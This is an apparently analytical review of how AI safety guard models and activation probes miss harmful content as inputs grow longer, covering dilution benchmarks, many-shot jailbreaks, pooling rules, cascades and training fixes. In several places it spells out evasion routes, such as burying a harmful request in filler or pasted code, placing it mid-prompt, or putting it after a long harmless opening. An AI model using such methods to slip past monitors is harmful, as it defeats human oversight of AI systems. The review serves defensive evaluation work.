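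A passage can sit at the start of the text, at the end, or at one of three points in between. Each passage appears in two versions, one among random blocks and one among blocks on a similar subject. This gives 2,200 harmful and 1,600 harmless inputs at each length. Since most source texts are short, even a 256-word input usually contains some filler. The longest inputs are about 43,000 tokens long. The guards ran at their default settings, and the main results record only the label each one gave.

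### Recall from 256 to 32,768 words

Average recall fell from 73% at the shortest length to 23% at the longest, but the guards differ enormously.

| Guard | Recall, 256 words | Recall, 1,024 | Recall, 4,096 | Recall, 16,384 | Recall, 32,768 | False-positive rate, 256 words | False-positive rate, 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 83.7% | 81.6% | 81.3% | 78.6% | 68.9% | 18.9% | 20.1% |
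| PolyGuard 7B | 91.9% | 89.2% | 87.0% | 74.4% | 50.3% | 32.8% | 22.2% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 87.9% | 84.6% | 80.0% | 62.8% | 33.5% | 15.3% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose | 56.5% | 44.5% | 39.3% | 31.1% | 10.3% | 3.6% | 1.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 66.1% | 37.7% | 25.9% | 15.7% | 14.5% | 7.9% | 1.8% |
| Nemotron Guard V2 8B | 64.4% | 47.3% | 17.1% | 21.7% | 25.1% | 7.9% | 15.0% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 41.5% | 21.6% | 6.7% | 0% | 0% | 4.3% | 0% |
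| WildGuard 7B | 86.4% | 76.3% | 13.7% | 2.3% | 0.1% | 16.3% | 43.1% |
| Mean of all 15 | 73.1% | 60.8% | 43.8% | 31.2% | 23.0% | 13.3% | 12.0% |

Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", which its strict mode counts as unsafe and its loose mode as safe.

At 256 words, WildGuard performed slightly better than gpt-oss-safeguard, with higher recall and fewer false positives. At 32,768 words, it caught 2 of the 2,200 harmful inputs, while gpt-oss-safeguard caught about 1,500. WildGuard's recall had already fallen to 14% at 4,096 words, so the 32,000-token context window of its base model, which only the longest inputs exceed, explains little of the drop. ShieldGemma flagged nothing at 16,384 words or more.

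The average false-positive rate fell by only 1.3 points, because increases in some configurations offset decreases in others. Eleven configurations flagged fewer harmless inputs at the longest length than at the shortest, by about 8 points on average, while the other four flagged more. The paper prints the 1.3-point change with the opposite sign, but the results in its table average to a fall.

Those four guards most often failed to give a readable verdict. Guards are supposed to answer in a fixed format, but some stopped doing so on long inputs. At 32,768 words, a program could not parse a verdict from 40% of WildGuard's outputs, 36% of Nemotron Guard V3's, and about 7% each of Nemotron Guard V2's and gpt-oss-safeguard's. Chen's team counted every such output as a miss if the input was harmful and a false alarm if it was harmless. If gpt-oss-safeguard's failures were equally common on harmful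 and harmless inputs, its recall on the outputs it completed was about 74%, not 69%.

An operator has to decide how to treat an unreadable verdict. If WildGuard's failures were also spread evenly across harmful and harmless inputs, and the operator counted each one as a flag, WildGuard would catch about 40% of harmful inputs and flag 43% of harmless ones. That is no better than flagging at random.

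Chen's team describes the fall in recall as monotonic, which is true of the average but not of every guard. Nemotron Guard V2 caught 17% of harmful inputs at 4,096 words and 25% at 32,768. Its false-positive rate fell from 18.8% to 15.0% over the same range, so it did not simply flag more inputs. It may have produced fewer unreadable outputs, which worsen both rates, but the paper reports their number only at the longest length, so this is a guess. Recall also recovered slightly between 16,384 and 32,768 words for Nemotron Guard V3, by 3 points, and for Llama Guard 4, by less than 1 point.

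### Repeating the harmful passage

In these inputs, the share of harmful words shrinks as the text grows. To separate the effect of length from that of dilution, Chen and colleagues also tested texts of up to 32,768 words filled entirely with copies of the harmful passage. Average recall on these texts fell from 85% to 68%, a drop of 18 points, compared with 51 points when Wikipedia text filled the space. The team concluded that dilution causes most of the loss and that the rest comes from length itself, for example when inputs exceed a guard's context window.

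The harmful passage's share of the text also predicts recall within the main benchmark. When the passage made up at least half of the text, the guard models caught 74% of harmful prompts and 84% of harmful responses. When it made up less than 0.5%, they caught 32% and 34%.

The control probably understates the effect of length. A passage repeated hundreds of times gives the guard hundreds of chances to detect it, including at the start and end of the text, where guards are most likely to detect it. A guard that flags any long, repetitive text would also do well on the control, and without repeated harmless passages for comparison, there is no way to tell whether some guards do this.

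Real attacks show a similar contrast. A many-shot jailbreak puts a long series of examples, in which a chatbot answers harmful requests, before the attacker's actual request. The examples are harmful too, so they dilute the harmful content very little. Llama Guard 3 caught 75% of 320 such prompts, which averaged 26,000 words, but only about 15% of harmful inputs of comparable length padded with Wikipedia text. Five of the six guards tested caught between 75% and 100% of the jailbreak prompts. YuFeng-XGuard caught only 11%, because it copied the format of the examples and 88% of its outputs were unreadable. Average recall still fell from 93% at about 4,000 words to 39% at about 64,000, so length reduces recall even when the whole input is harmful.

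She, Peterson and colleagues (2025) drew a different conclusion about length in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, which studied retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a system looks up documents and adds them to the user's question. They gave 6,795 harmful requests to five guards, with and without Wikipedia documents. Three guards were versions of Llama Guard, and two were general gpt-oss models prompted to act as guards. Adding five documents changed the verdict on 11% of requests on average, and 72% of the changes turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. Llama Guard 4 changed its verdict most often, on 24% of requests, nearly always from unsafe to safe.

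One document caused most of these changes, and going from one to ten added few. She and her colleagues therefore thought it unlikely that length was the main cause, but the pattern fits dilution reasonably well. If a 20-word request comes with documents of 500 words each, the first document cuts the request's share of the text from 100% to 4%, and nine more cut it to 0.4%. Llama Guard 3 shows a similar pattern in the Wikipedia benchmark, where it lost more than half of its 52 points by 1,024 words. The losses in the RAG test are much smaller overall, perhaps because direct harmful requests are easier to recognise than many of the passages Chen's team used.

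Guards caught passages at the start or end of a long prompt far more often than passages in between. Dilution alone can't explain this, because moving a passage doesn't change its share of the text. The gap grew from 7 points at 256 words to 31 points at 16,384. In responses, guards did best at every length when the passage came first. GuardReasoner and Nemotron Reasoning, which both write out their reasoning, had some of the largest gaps between the edges and the middle, at 38 and 44 points. When prompts doubled from 16,384 to 32,768 words, recall for passages at the end fell from 55% to 31%, and the advantage of that position disappeared.

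### From attention to the verdict

Chen and colleagues looked for the cause inside six guards: Llama Guard 3, Nemotron Guard V2 and V3, PolyGuard, Qwen3Guard and YuFeng-XGuard. They measured attention from the last input token, where the guard computes its verdict logits, to the harmful passage, the filler and the surrounding template.

As the text grew, attention shifted from the passage to the filler. The margin between the "unsafe" and "safe" logits shrank in all six guards, and in several it fell below zero for many harmful inputs, changing the verdict to safe. With the repeated passage, attention to harmful text was higher at 32,768 words than at 256, and most margins stayed level or rose slightly. These results only partly explain the control's 18-point drop in recall across all the guards. The rest probably came from guards outside the six, unreadable outputs and context limits.

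Attention, margin and recall all fall with length, so they would correlate even if none of them influenced the others. To control for this, the team calculated partial correlations, which remove each measure's linear dependence on the logarithm of length. They used 48 data points, one for each guard at each length.

| Pair | Correlation | Partial correlation, given length |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to the passage and margin | 0.76 | 0.65 |
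| Margin and recall | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Attention to the passage and recall | 0.73 | 0.56 |

Margin and recall are linked nearly by definition, because a guard labels an input unsafe when its margin is positive, and recall is the share of harmful inputs it labels unsafe. The link between attention and margin is more informative, but the 48 data points come from only six guards, and a guard that attends more to harmful passages may also have larger margins for unrelated reasons. The team presents the correlations as consistent with the proposed chain and does not claim that they prove cause.

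Interventions offer a more direct test. On inputs of 8,192 words and more, the six guards caught 47.8% of harmful inputs. When the team let them see only the harmful passage and the template, recall rose to 70.2%. When it showed them the same amount of random filler instead, recall fell to 24.0%. Shortening the input therefore improves recall only if the harmful text is kept. The 24.0% is odd because no harmful text was visible in that condition. Either the guards flagged scraps of harmless encyclopedia text, or information about the passage had reached the filler tokens before the team hid the passage.

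The team also directly increased attention to the harmful passage in the 5% of each guard's heads that most consistently attend to it over the filler. Most of these heads are in the middle and later layers. Multiplying their attention to the passage by two, four and eight raised recall by 1.5, 3.8 and 6.4 points. Doing the same to randomly chosen heads had almost no effect. This is good evidence that weak attention in the selected heads contributes to the misses. But it is only part of the explanation, because even the eightfold increase recovered less than a third of the 22 points that the guards gained when given the passage alone.

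Mostly the same heads attend to the passage in the general models that the guards were made from, but less strongly. At 32,768 words, Llama Guard 3's top heads give 9.4% of their attention to the passage, compared with 1.8% for the top heads of the Llama model it was made from. Training on safety labels seems to have strengthened an existing ability to find relevant text.

### Filler that guards had already approved

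The false-positive rate stays stable largely because of how the filler was chosen. The team discarded every block that any of its filtering guards flagged as unsafe, so the remaining text contains almost nothing those guards would flag. Ordinary documents do contain such passages. If a guard would flag one ordinary block in a hundred, 62% of unfiltered harmless texts of 32,768 words would contain at least one such block. The benchmark tests how filler dilutes a harmful block, but the filtering largely prevents harmless blocks that a guard would flag from accumulating as the text grows. A guard that reads the whole text may dilute those blocks too, but the benchmark cannot show whether it does.

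*AprielGuard* includes a comparison on less tidy text, the records of AI agents at work, some of which reach 32,000 tokens. One of its measures is how often guards report an attack, such as a jailbreak, where there is none. *AprielGuard* gives this rate for short public test sets and for the agent records:

| Guard | False-positive rate, public sets | False-positive rate, agent records |
|---|---|---|
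| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 16% | 90% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 3B | 16% | 62% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 6% | 27% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 12% | 6% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 23% | 6% |

Agent records differ from short prompts in format and content as well as length, so these figures do not isolate the effect of length. But they show that a guard's false-positive rate can rise steeply on long, realistic inputs, and that the rate can rise for one guard and fall for another in the same family. An operator who relied on the Wikipedia results would not expect either of these changes.

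Chen and colleagues checked whether their results depend on Wikipedia by hiding 800 of the passages in real chatbot conversations, source code and Chinese Wikipedia text. The six guards' average recall fell as the input grew longer in all three kinds of text.

| Filler | Recall, 256 words | Recall, 2,048 | Recall, 8,192 | Recall, 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot conversations | 68.7% | 44.0% | 30.3% | 27.3% |
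| Source code | 83.7% | 66.0% | 57.0% | 49.0% |
| Chinese Wikipedia | 71.7% | 51.0% | 44.3% | 38.7% |

The fall in recall is therefore not limited to English encyclopedia text. Each combination of length and filler had only about 50 harmful passages, so differences of a few points mean little. The effect of filler type is larger. At 256 words, the guards' recall was already 15 points higher when the same harmful passages were in code rather than in conversations.

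The check includes no false-positive rates, so it is unclear whether guards detect harm more easily in code or just flag code more often. With conversations as filler, average F1 over all lengths was 47%, not much above average recall. On a set that is half harmful, a guard with 43% recall and 90% precision would have an F1 of 58%. The lower observed F1 suggests that real conversations set off a fair number of false alarms, although averaging over six very different guards makes this comparison imprecise.

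In the main benchmark, recall was also 2 to 4 points higher when the filler was on a similar subject to the passage. The team suggests that related text keeps the guard sensitive to the risk. A general tendency to flag alarming subjects could produce the same result, and the paper again gives no separate false-positive rates. In the RAG test, documents related to a harmful request changed some guards' verdicts more often than random documents did, and other guards' verdicts less often.

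### What a new threshold could recover

In 11 of the 15 configurations, recall and the false-positive rate both fell. This is consistent with a drop in margins for harmful and harmless texts alike, which a lower threshold would partly correct. She et al. found the same tendency with retrieved documents. On 1,569 harmless requests that sound dangerous, adding the documents changed about 14% of verdicts, and two thirds of those changes corrected a false alarm. Harmless Wikipedia text pushed verdicts towards "safe" for both harmful and harmless requests. Neither study reports AUROC by length, so neither directly measures how well the models still separate harmful from harmless texts as inputs grow.

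Qwen3Guard's two modes act as two thresholds, which allows a rough estimate of how much recall falls with length at a similar false-positive rate. In loose mode, the false-positive rate happened to stay between 3.4% and 4.0% at all the lengths in the table up to 16,384 words, while recall fell from 56.5% to 31.1%. At 32,768 words, strict mode had a false-positive rate of 4.8%, slightly higher than loose mode's at 256 words, but its recall was only 33.5%. Length therefore did more than shift the guard's scores. It lowered recall by about 25 points at a false-positive rate of about 4%, and no change of threshold would recover that loss at the same rate.

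The strict mode's recall fell 54 points, from 87.9% to 33.5%. Interpolating between the two modes at 256 words gives a recall of about 60% at a false-positive rate of 4.8%. By this estimate, about half of the loss comes from the guard flagging fewer texts overall, and about half from it distinguishing harmful from harmless texts less well. The split may be quite different for other guards, most of which have only one operating point in the results.

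Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, tested Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral models, which are general language models rather than guards. They mixed harmful and harmless sentences, mostly social media posts, into numbered lists and asked the models for the numbers of the harmful ones. The lists ran from 600 to 6,000 tokens, with some of up to 30,000 for the two models that could accept inputs that long. Harmful sentences made up between 5% and 50% of each list, and the researchers repeated every setting 128 times with different sentences.

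The models flagged far too many sentences when given one at a time. Llama 3 caught 89% of hate speech but flagged 71% of all sentences in a set where only 38% were hateful. When given lists, the models flagged roughly the right number of sentences but often the wrong ones. When Ghorbanpour and Fraser added harmless sentences while keeping the number of harmful ones fixed, recall and precision both fell.

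Precision falls as the share of harmful sentences falls, even if the model separates harmful from harmless sentences equally well, so results at a fixed share are more informative. At a fixed share, recall still fell in longer lists, while the number of flags stayed close to the true number of harmful sentences. If 25 of 100 sentences are harmful and a model flags 25, it flags one harmless sentence for each harmful one it misses. The drop in recall therefore suggests poorer separation of harmful from harmless sentences, not only a stricter threshold. But finding every harmful sentence is harder than detecting that a text contains one, so the size of the drop doesn't apply to guards that give a single verdict.

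Position had a different effect here than in the guard benchmark. In lists of 1,500 tokens, the models generally did best when the harmful sentences were near the beginning and worst when they were near the end. They also found explicit abuse more easily than implied abuse, so tests that hide blunt requests in long text may overestimate recall on subtler harm.

Ronchetti measured AUROC by length for the classifier that works from labelled examples, using natural prompts without added filler. Averaged over two models, AUROC was 0.74 on prompts of up to 256 tokens, 0.68 on those of up to 1,000 and 0.55 on longer ones. A separate test could tell harmful long prompts from harmless ones about equally well from their first, middle or last 256 tokens, so the harm was not confined to a short passage. Dilution by harmless text is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the drop. A better explanation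 is that all the classifier's examples were short. The result concerns a different kind of classifier, but it shows why hidden-passage tests should be paired with tests on naturally long texts.

### Training on long texts, and reasoning about them

ServiceNow trained AprielGuard on inputs of up to 32,000 tokens, and its long-input results differ greatly from the averages above. On 282 texts of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, *AprielGuard* reports 96% recall for harmful content with a 1% false-positive rate. For attacks such as planted instructions, recall is 98% and the false-positive rate is 11%. The harmful material appears at different positions, from the beginning of the text to the end.

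The result shows that a guard reading the whole text can find short harmful passages, at least in material its developers chose. But more than half of the texts are under 16,000 tokens, and if half are harmless, a false-positive rate of 1% means the guard wrongly flagged only one or two. No other guard was tested on these texts. On the short public sets, AprielGuard had a lower recall, 89%, and a higher false-positive rate, 11%. Longer input is unlikely to have made it more accurate, so the long test is probably easier than the public ones or closer to the training data.

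AprielGuard can also write out its reasoning before giving a verdict, but this lowered its recall of harmful content, especially on longer material. Recall fell from 89% to 87% on the public sets, from 77% to 67% on agent records and from 96% to 78% on the long texts. The false-positive rate changed by at most one percentage point. This fits the explanation from Bansal's group that reasoning cannot recover what the model missed while reading.

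Results for other guards are more mixed. In the Wikipedia benchmark, gpt-oss-safeguard, which reasons, held up best, but Nemotron Reasoning fell from 77% to 15%. In the RAG test, telling gpt-oss-120B to reason longer reduced changed verdicts by only 0.5 points for requests and 1.5 points for responses. With the same instruction, the smaller gpt-oss-20B ran out of tokens before reaching a verdict in about a fifth of cases.

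## Probes that read a model's activations

A guard model's attention determines how much each token counts towards the verdict, while in a probe much of this depends on a pooling rule that the developer chooses. The choice of rule matters fairly little on short prompts, but on prompts of about 900,000 tokens, Google DeepMind found that a probe with one rule missed nearly every attack, a probe with another flagged most harmless prompts, and a probe with a third did neither.

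### Training a probe

Training starts with texts labelled harmful or harmless. The developer runs the watched model on each text and saves the activations at one or more layers, where the model represents every token as a vector of several thousand numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

z = w · x + b

Here x is the token's vector, w the list of weights and b the constant. The sigmoid function, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), turns the score into a probability of harm. Training adjusts w and b to minimize the cross-entropy loss,

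L = −y ln(p) − (1 − y) ln(1 − p)

where y is 1 for a harmful text and 0 for a harmless one. The loss is near zero when p is close to the label and grows without limit as the probe becomes confidently wrong. The watched model itself does not change.

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced linear probes to measure how well a linear rule can separate classes at each layer of a network. Fitting such a rule is a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally best. Many newer probes first pass each activation vector through a small neural network, so they lose this guarantee and their results depend partly on the random starting weights.

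Labels usually apply to a whole text, but the probe scores every token. The developer therefore has to pool the token scores both in training and in use, and the pooling rule can differ between the two.

### Five pooling rules

Suppose a text has N tokens and the probe gives token j the score vⱼ. A mean probe takes the plain average:

score = (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_N) / N

An attention probe also computes a relevance logit sⱼ for each token and takes a weighted average:

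score = Σ e^(sⱼ) vⱼ / Σ e^(sⱼ)

The probe can update this average as the model reads, without storing earlier tokens. Each new token closes a fraction of the gap between the average and its own score, equal to the token's share of the total weight so far. If all tokens have equal weight, token 900,000 closes about a millionth of the gap.

An exponential moving average, or EMA, keeps that fraction constant:

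Eⱼ = α vⱼ + (1 − α) Eⱼ₋₁

With α = 0.5, each token counts half as much as the one after it, so the average mostly reflects the last few tokens. The probe's score for the text is the highest value the average reaches.

A maximum-per-head probe has several heads, each with its own scoring weights. It takes the highest token score from each head and adds them up:

score = Σₕ maxⱼ vₕ,ⱼ

A probe that uses the maximum of rolling means averages the scores in every stretch of, say, ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest average.

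The table compares the rules, using one head, on a text whose harmless tokens score −3. The harmful passage is ten consecutive tokens that score +6. In the last column, the text has no harmful passage, but one harmless token scores +6. The attention probe gives every +6 token a relevance logit 8 higher than the other tokens.

| Pooling rule | Harmful passage in 1,000 tokens | Harmful passage in 900,000 tokens | One stray token in 900,000 |
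|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −2.91 | −2.9999 | −2.99999 |
| Attention | +5.71 | −2.71 | −2.97 |
| Maximum of EMA | +5.99 | +5.99 | +1.5 |
| Maximum | +6 | +6 | +6 |
| Maximum of rolling means | +6 | +6 | −2.1 |

At a threshold of 0, the attention probe catches the passage in the short text but misses it in the long one. The maximum and the EMA catch it at both lengths, but the stray token also triggers them. Only the rolling mean gives the right answer in every column. Its advantage depends on false alarms coming from isolated tokens, because a harmless passage with ten alarming tokens in a row would trigger it too.

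### Tests on Gemini

Kramár and colleagues trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The 3,175 training examples consisted of 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 short harmless prompts and 41 attacks spread over several turns. The team trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest error on short validation prompts. They also used those prompts to set the threshold.

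To build the long test prompts, the team asked Gemini to recall public code repositories related to a request and put the request before or after the code. The team placed some attacks just before the last repository instead. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, close to Gemini's limit of about a million, and the team built the attacks in a similar way. In the table, "short traffic" means ordinary coding prompts.

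| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Short traffic flagged | Long attacks missed | Long traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.7% | 1.1% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 0.3% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Maximum of EMA | 11.4% | 1.0% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Maximum per head, 10 heads | 15.3% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Maximum per head, 20 heads | 9.5% | 1.1% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Maximum of rolling means | 8.6% | 0.7% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
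| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 0.6% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted as a monitor | 8.6% | 0.3% | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted as a monitor | 11.4% | 0.7% | 55.4% | 0.2% |

On short prompts, every probe missed between 9% and 15% of attacks and flagged about 1% of ordinary traffic or less. These results do not predict those in the next two columns, and tests on short public datasets would not have predicted them either. On 12 classification tasks with a Gemma model, where training and test texts were similar, attention probes were among the best designs.

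In Kramár and colleagues' results, the attention probe flagged none of the harmless long prompts and missed nearly nine in ten attacks, as expected from dilution. This contradicts their statement that attention probes flag too much on long inputs. Probes based on maxima mostly did flag too much, as expected from accumulation.

The team selected the probe with rolling means for further tests. It has ten heads and weights the tokens within each ten-token window by attention. This weakens the protection against stray tokens somewhat, because a token that gets nearly all the attention in its window is barely averaged with the others. The probe still flagged only 10 of 812 harmless long prompts. The published miss rates for nearly all the classifiers fit a sample of 231 long attacks, so the probe probably missed seven. With so few misses, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 1.5% to 6%.

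Probes that use each head's maximum seem to flag far more harmless long prompts when they have more heads. Probes with 10 heads flagged 8% of these prompts, while those with 20 heads flagged 82%. Each head's maximum rises with prompt length, and the probe adds these increases together. But part of the gap may be chance, because results for these probes varied widely between random starting points.

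The long attacks are also artificial. Each is a complete request placed beside code, which suits a probe that detects evidence concentrated in one place. The selected probe did much worse on other attacks, missing 26% of those that developed over several turns and 42% of those that Gemini had rewritten as stories. Most of the training examples were single short prompts, and neither of these test sets is made up of very long inputs. Good results at 900,000 tokens therefore do not show that the probe can detect harm that emerges gradually.

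### What the thresholds hide

The study gives no AUROC for the long prompts, but a single threshold sets a lower limit on it. Every harmful text above the threshold scores higher than every harmless text below it, so

AUROC ≥ recall × (1 − false-positive rate)

This gives a limit of about 0.96 (0.970 × 0.988) for the selected probe, 0.92 for the 10-head maximum and 0.85 for the EMA. These probes therefore still separated harmful from harmless prompts at 900,000 tokens, and a threshold set on long prompts could have balanced their errors better.

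The 20-head maximum appears useless at its original threshold, where it flagged 82% of harmless long prompts and its error rates imply only an AUROC of at least 0.18. Kramár and colleagues repeated the selection with misses counting a fifth as much, which favours higher thresholds. The same design then flagged 23% of harmless long prompts and missed 0.9% of long attacks. If both results came from the same trained probe, its AUROC was at least 0.76, and most of its original false alarms came from a badly placed threshold. However, the new weighting may have selected a different one of the 100 versions.

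This calculation is almost uninformative for the mean and attention probes. The attention probe caught about 12% of the long attacks without flagging any harmless long prompt, so its scores still distinguished some attacks from harmless prompts, and a lower threshold might have caught more. The mean probe caught 0.9% of attacks and flagged 0.5% of harmless prompts, so it was close to guessing at that threshold.

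An attention probe of the same design missed only 1.3% of long attacks when its training data included some long prompts. The activations at 900,000 tokens therefore still contained the evidence of harm, but the probe trained on short prompts had learned relevance weights that could not separate that evidence from so much other text.

### The cost of long training examples

Training on long prompts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, mainly because of the expense of handling the data. If each token's vector has 5,000 numbers of two bytes each, the activations for a 100-token prompt take up one megabyte, and those for a million-token prompt take up ten gigabytes. The full set of activations did not fit in accelerator memory, even on large clusters, so the team built a system to move them in and out during training.

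The price also limits how many designs a developer can try. The team generated and tested about 2,500 probe designs with AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. The best design missed 4.8% of long attacks and flagged 1.7% of harmless long prompts. It uses the highest and lowest values of each feature across the text, so it too relies on extremes. It learned its weights from short prompts, but the search used some long prompts to score candidate designs. The rolling-means result is therefore stronger evidence that a design can generalise to long inputs without any long data.

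### A single number for many errors

To compare probes across nine test sets, Kramár and colleagues combined the error rates into a weighted average:

weighted error = Σ wᵢ × errorᵢ / Σ wᵢ

The false-positive rate on ordinary traffic has a weight of 50, the miss rate 5, and the false-positive rate on harmless security questions 2. One extra percentage point of false alarms on ordinary traffic therefore counts as much as ten extra points of missed attacks. The team chose these weights because attacks are rare and it wanted to almost never flag ordinary users. It accepted more false alarms on security questions, which are hard to tell apart from attacks.

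The weighting is reasonable for a product with many harmless users, but it can hide failures on long inputs. The attention probe's weighted error was only 3.5%, even though it missed 88% of long attacks. A 20-head rolling-means probe, tested with a plain maximum, missed none of them and flagged 6.5% of harmless long prompts, but it ranked lower because its weighted error was 4.5%. An operator who looked only at weighted error could choose a probe that anyone can evade by pasting in enough code.

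### Matching training to use

Kramár and colleagues trained a probe with attention pooling, then replaced the pooling with a maximum after training. It flagged 44% of harmless long prompts, compared with 8% for the 10-head probe trained with the maximum. Training with an average does little to stop isolated tokens from scoring high, because they barely affect the average, but they determine the result once the probe takes a maximum.

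Anthropic's probes address this problem in the loss function. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a linear probe reads activations from all layers of a Claude model and scores each token as the model writes. A flag at any token stops the response, so in practice the highest score decides. During training, the probe averages its logits over a sliding window of 16 tokens, giving a smoothed logit z̄ₜ at each position t. It then weights the loss at each position by

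wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ / τ) / Σ exp(z̄ / τ)

where τ controls how strongly the weight concentrates on the highest scores. In a harmless conversation, the position that looks most harmful gets the largest weight, so training pushes down exactly the peaks that would cause false alarms. In a harmful conversation, positions that look harmless get almost no weight. The probe can then give a low score to an innocent opening even if the conversation turns harmful later. With equal weights, training would push up the score of that opening because the label covers the whole conversation.

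*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an earlier Anthropic system in which the classifier that watched the model's output could use the highest probability so far as its prediction. Training on this running maximum matched how the classifier was used, but it could be unstable because only the highest-scoring token contributed to learning. The developers therefore gradually shifted between a loss on every token and a loss on the running maximum. The softmax weights in the newer system are a smoother compromise because several high-scoring positions can contribute at once.

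Cunningham and colleagues found that smoothing and weighting each reduced the share of successful attacks, and that the two together worked best. When running the probes, they replace the sliding window with an exponential moving average because it needs only one stored number. They tested the probes on about 7,000 conversations from people trying to break the safeguards, cut to at most 20,000 tokens. The results support the training method but don't show how the probes perform on inputs 45 times as long.

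*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) compares probe designs. It describes OpenAI's probes, which Makelov and colleagues described in November 2026, as using attention pooling with decay and learning from one label per turn. If the decay reduces the weight of older tokens, as the name suggests, it would limit how much earlier text can dilute a new harmful passage, but it would also make the probe lose evidence from much earlier in the input. The comparison does not cover these probes' accuracy on long inputs. Alfano and colleagues built the Iris Cyber Probe, which replaces pooling with a small recurrent network.

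### Cascades

An operator can run a probe on every input and send only some to a language model for a closer look. In the cascade that Kramár and colleagues studied, the probe has two thresholds. It passes prompts that score below the lower threshold and flags those that score above the upper one. A language model decides the cases in between.

To choose the thresholds, the team started with a cascade that sends every validation prompt to the language model. They then moved the two thresholds inwards step by step, so that the probe classified the lowest-scoring prompts as harmless and the highest-scoring ones as harmful. At each step, the algorithm moved the threshold that added the least error per language-model call saved. The error sometimes fell, because the probe was right on some prompts that the language model got wrong. This procedure gives the lowest available error for each number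 of language-model calls.

A cascade of the probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. At its lowest error, the cascade passed 8% of prompts to Flash according to the study's main figure, or about 3% according to its appendix. The uncertainty ranges of most of the cascades overlap, so the study is better evidence for the cost savings than for the exact ranking of cascades.

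A cascade can correct a probe's mistake only if the score falls between the two thresholds, so that the input goes to the language model. If dilution pushes the scores of long attacks below the lower threshold, the language model never receives those attacks. The mean probe would probably fail this way, since it scores long attacks much like harmless text. Accumulation is less harmful in a cascade as long as the extra false alarms land between the thresholds, because the language model can correct them. The extra language model calls take computing time, and long inputs take the most.

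The second stage must also be accurate on long prompts. Flash Lite missed 55% of the long attacks when used alone, so deferring long prompts to it could turn correct flags into misses. The selected probe missed fewer long attacks than Flash or the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, which missed 13%.

The probe in the first stage of Anthropic's cascade has only one threshold, passing everything below it and escalating everything above it to a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5 classifier. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's logit plus 0.45 times the classifier's. The two make fairly different mistakes, and combining them worked better than using either alone. In a month of production traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% and the whole system would have refused 0.05%, so the second stage cleared roughly 99 of every 100 escalated cases. Cunningham and colleagues do not break these rates down by length.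 Since the probe checks every token, long conversations probably account for a disproportionate share of the escalations.

### Comparing activations with stored examples

kNNGuard, the classifier that works from labelled examples, needs no training. Its reference bank holds activations from 50 harmless and 50 harmful texts. Ronchetti audited it on two small open models, Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E4B-it, with prompts of up to 6,459 tokens.

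For each text, kNNGuard takes the last token's vector at nine layers. It rescales the vectors using the reference bank's mean and standard deviation, then finds the 13 most similar examples in the bank at each layer. These examples vote on whether the text is harmful, with closer ones counting more. The final activation score gives more weight to layers where the bank's two classes are further apart. A separate branch applies the same voting to sentence embeddings, which are vectors from a small text-encoding model. kNNGuard then uses the more confident branch, or blends the two if their confidence is about equal.

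The examples in the standard bank are at most 256 tokens long. With this bank, the activation branch's AUROC on harmful content fell from 0.742 on the shortest prompts to 0.554 on prompts longer than 1,000 tokens. Ronchetti attributes the drop in performance on long inputs to drift in the activations, truncation by the text encoder after 256 tokens, and dilution when a single vector has to represent a whole document.

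Truncation affects only the embedding branch, which kept an AUROC of 0.785 on long prompts, so it does not explain this drop. It matters more in a second task, checking whether an answer agrees with a source document, because the answer comes at the end and truncation removed it from every long input.

Ronchetti addressed drift by building a second bank from examples longer than 512 tokens and using it for every input longer than 256 tokens. The table gives AUROC on harmful content in the long prompts, averaged over the two models.

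| Reference bank | Activations | Text embeddings | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short examples only | 0.554 | 0.785 | 0.721 |
| Short and long examples mixed | 0.672 | 0.895 | 0.876 |
| Separate bank of long examples | 0.722 | 0.894 | 0.886 |
| Separate long bank, scores from several positions | 0.828 | 0.853 | 0.853 |

Mixing short and long examples in one bank also helped, but it lowered the combined AUROC on short prompts, from 0.746 to 0.700 on Gemma. Separate banks avoid this loss because short prompts still use the original bank. The operator only has to count the tokens to choose a bank, which adds no delay.

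The classifier in the last row addresses dilution by reading the activations at every 256th token, rather than only the final one, and averaging the two highest scores. This raised the activation branch's AUROC from 0.722 to 0.828, while using only the highest score raised it to 0.815. The last row also uses a different text encoder, which is why the embedding and combined results fell.

Text embeddings alone performed about as well as any combination. With either bank that included long examples, an encoder reading only the first 256 tokens had an AUROC of nearly 0.90. The opening is often enough because the harm in these prompts appears in more than one passage. An attacker who put a harmful request after a long harmless introduction would easily get past such an encoder.

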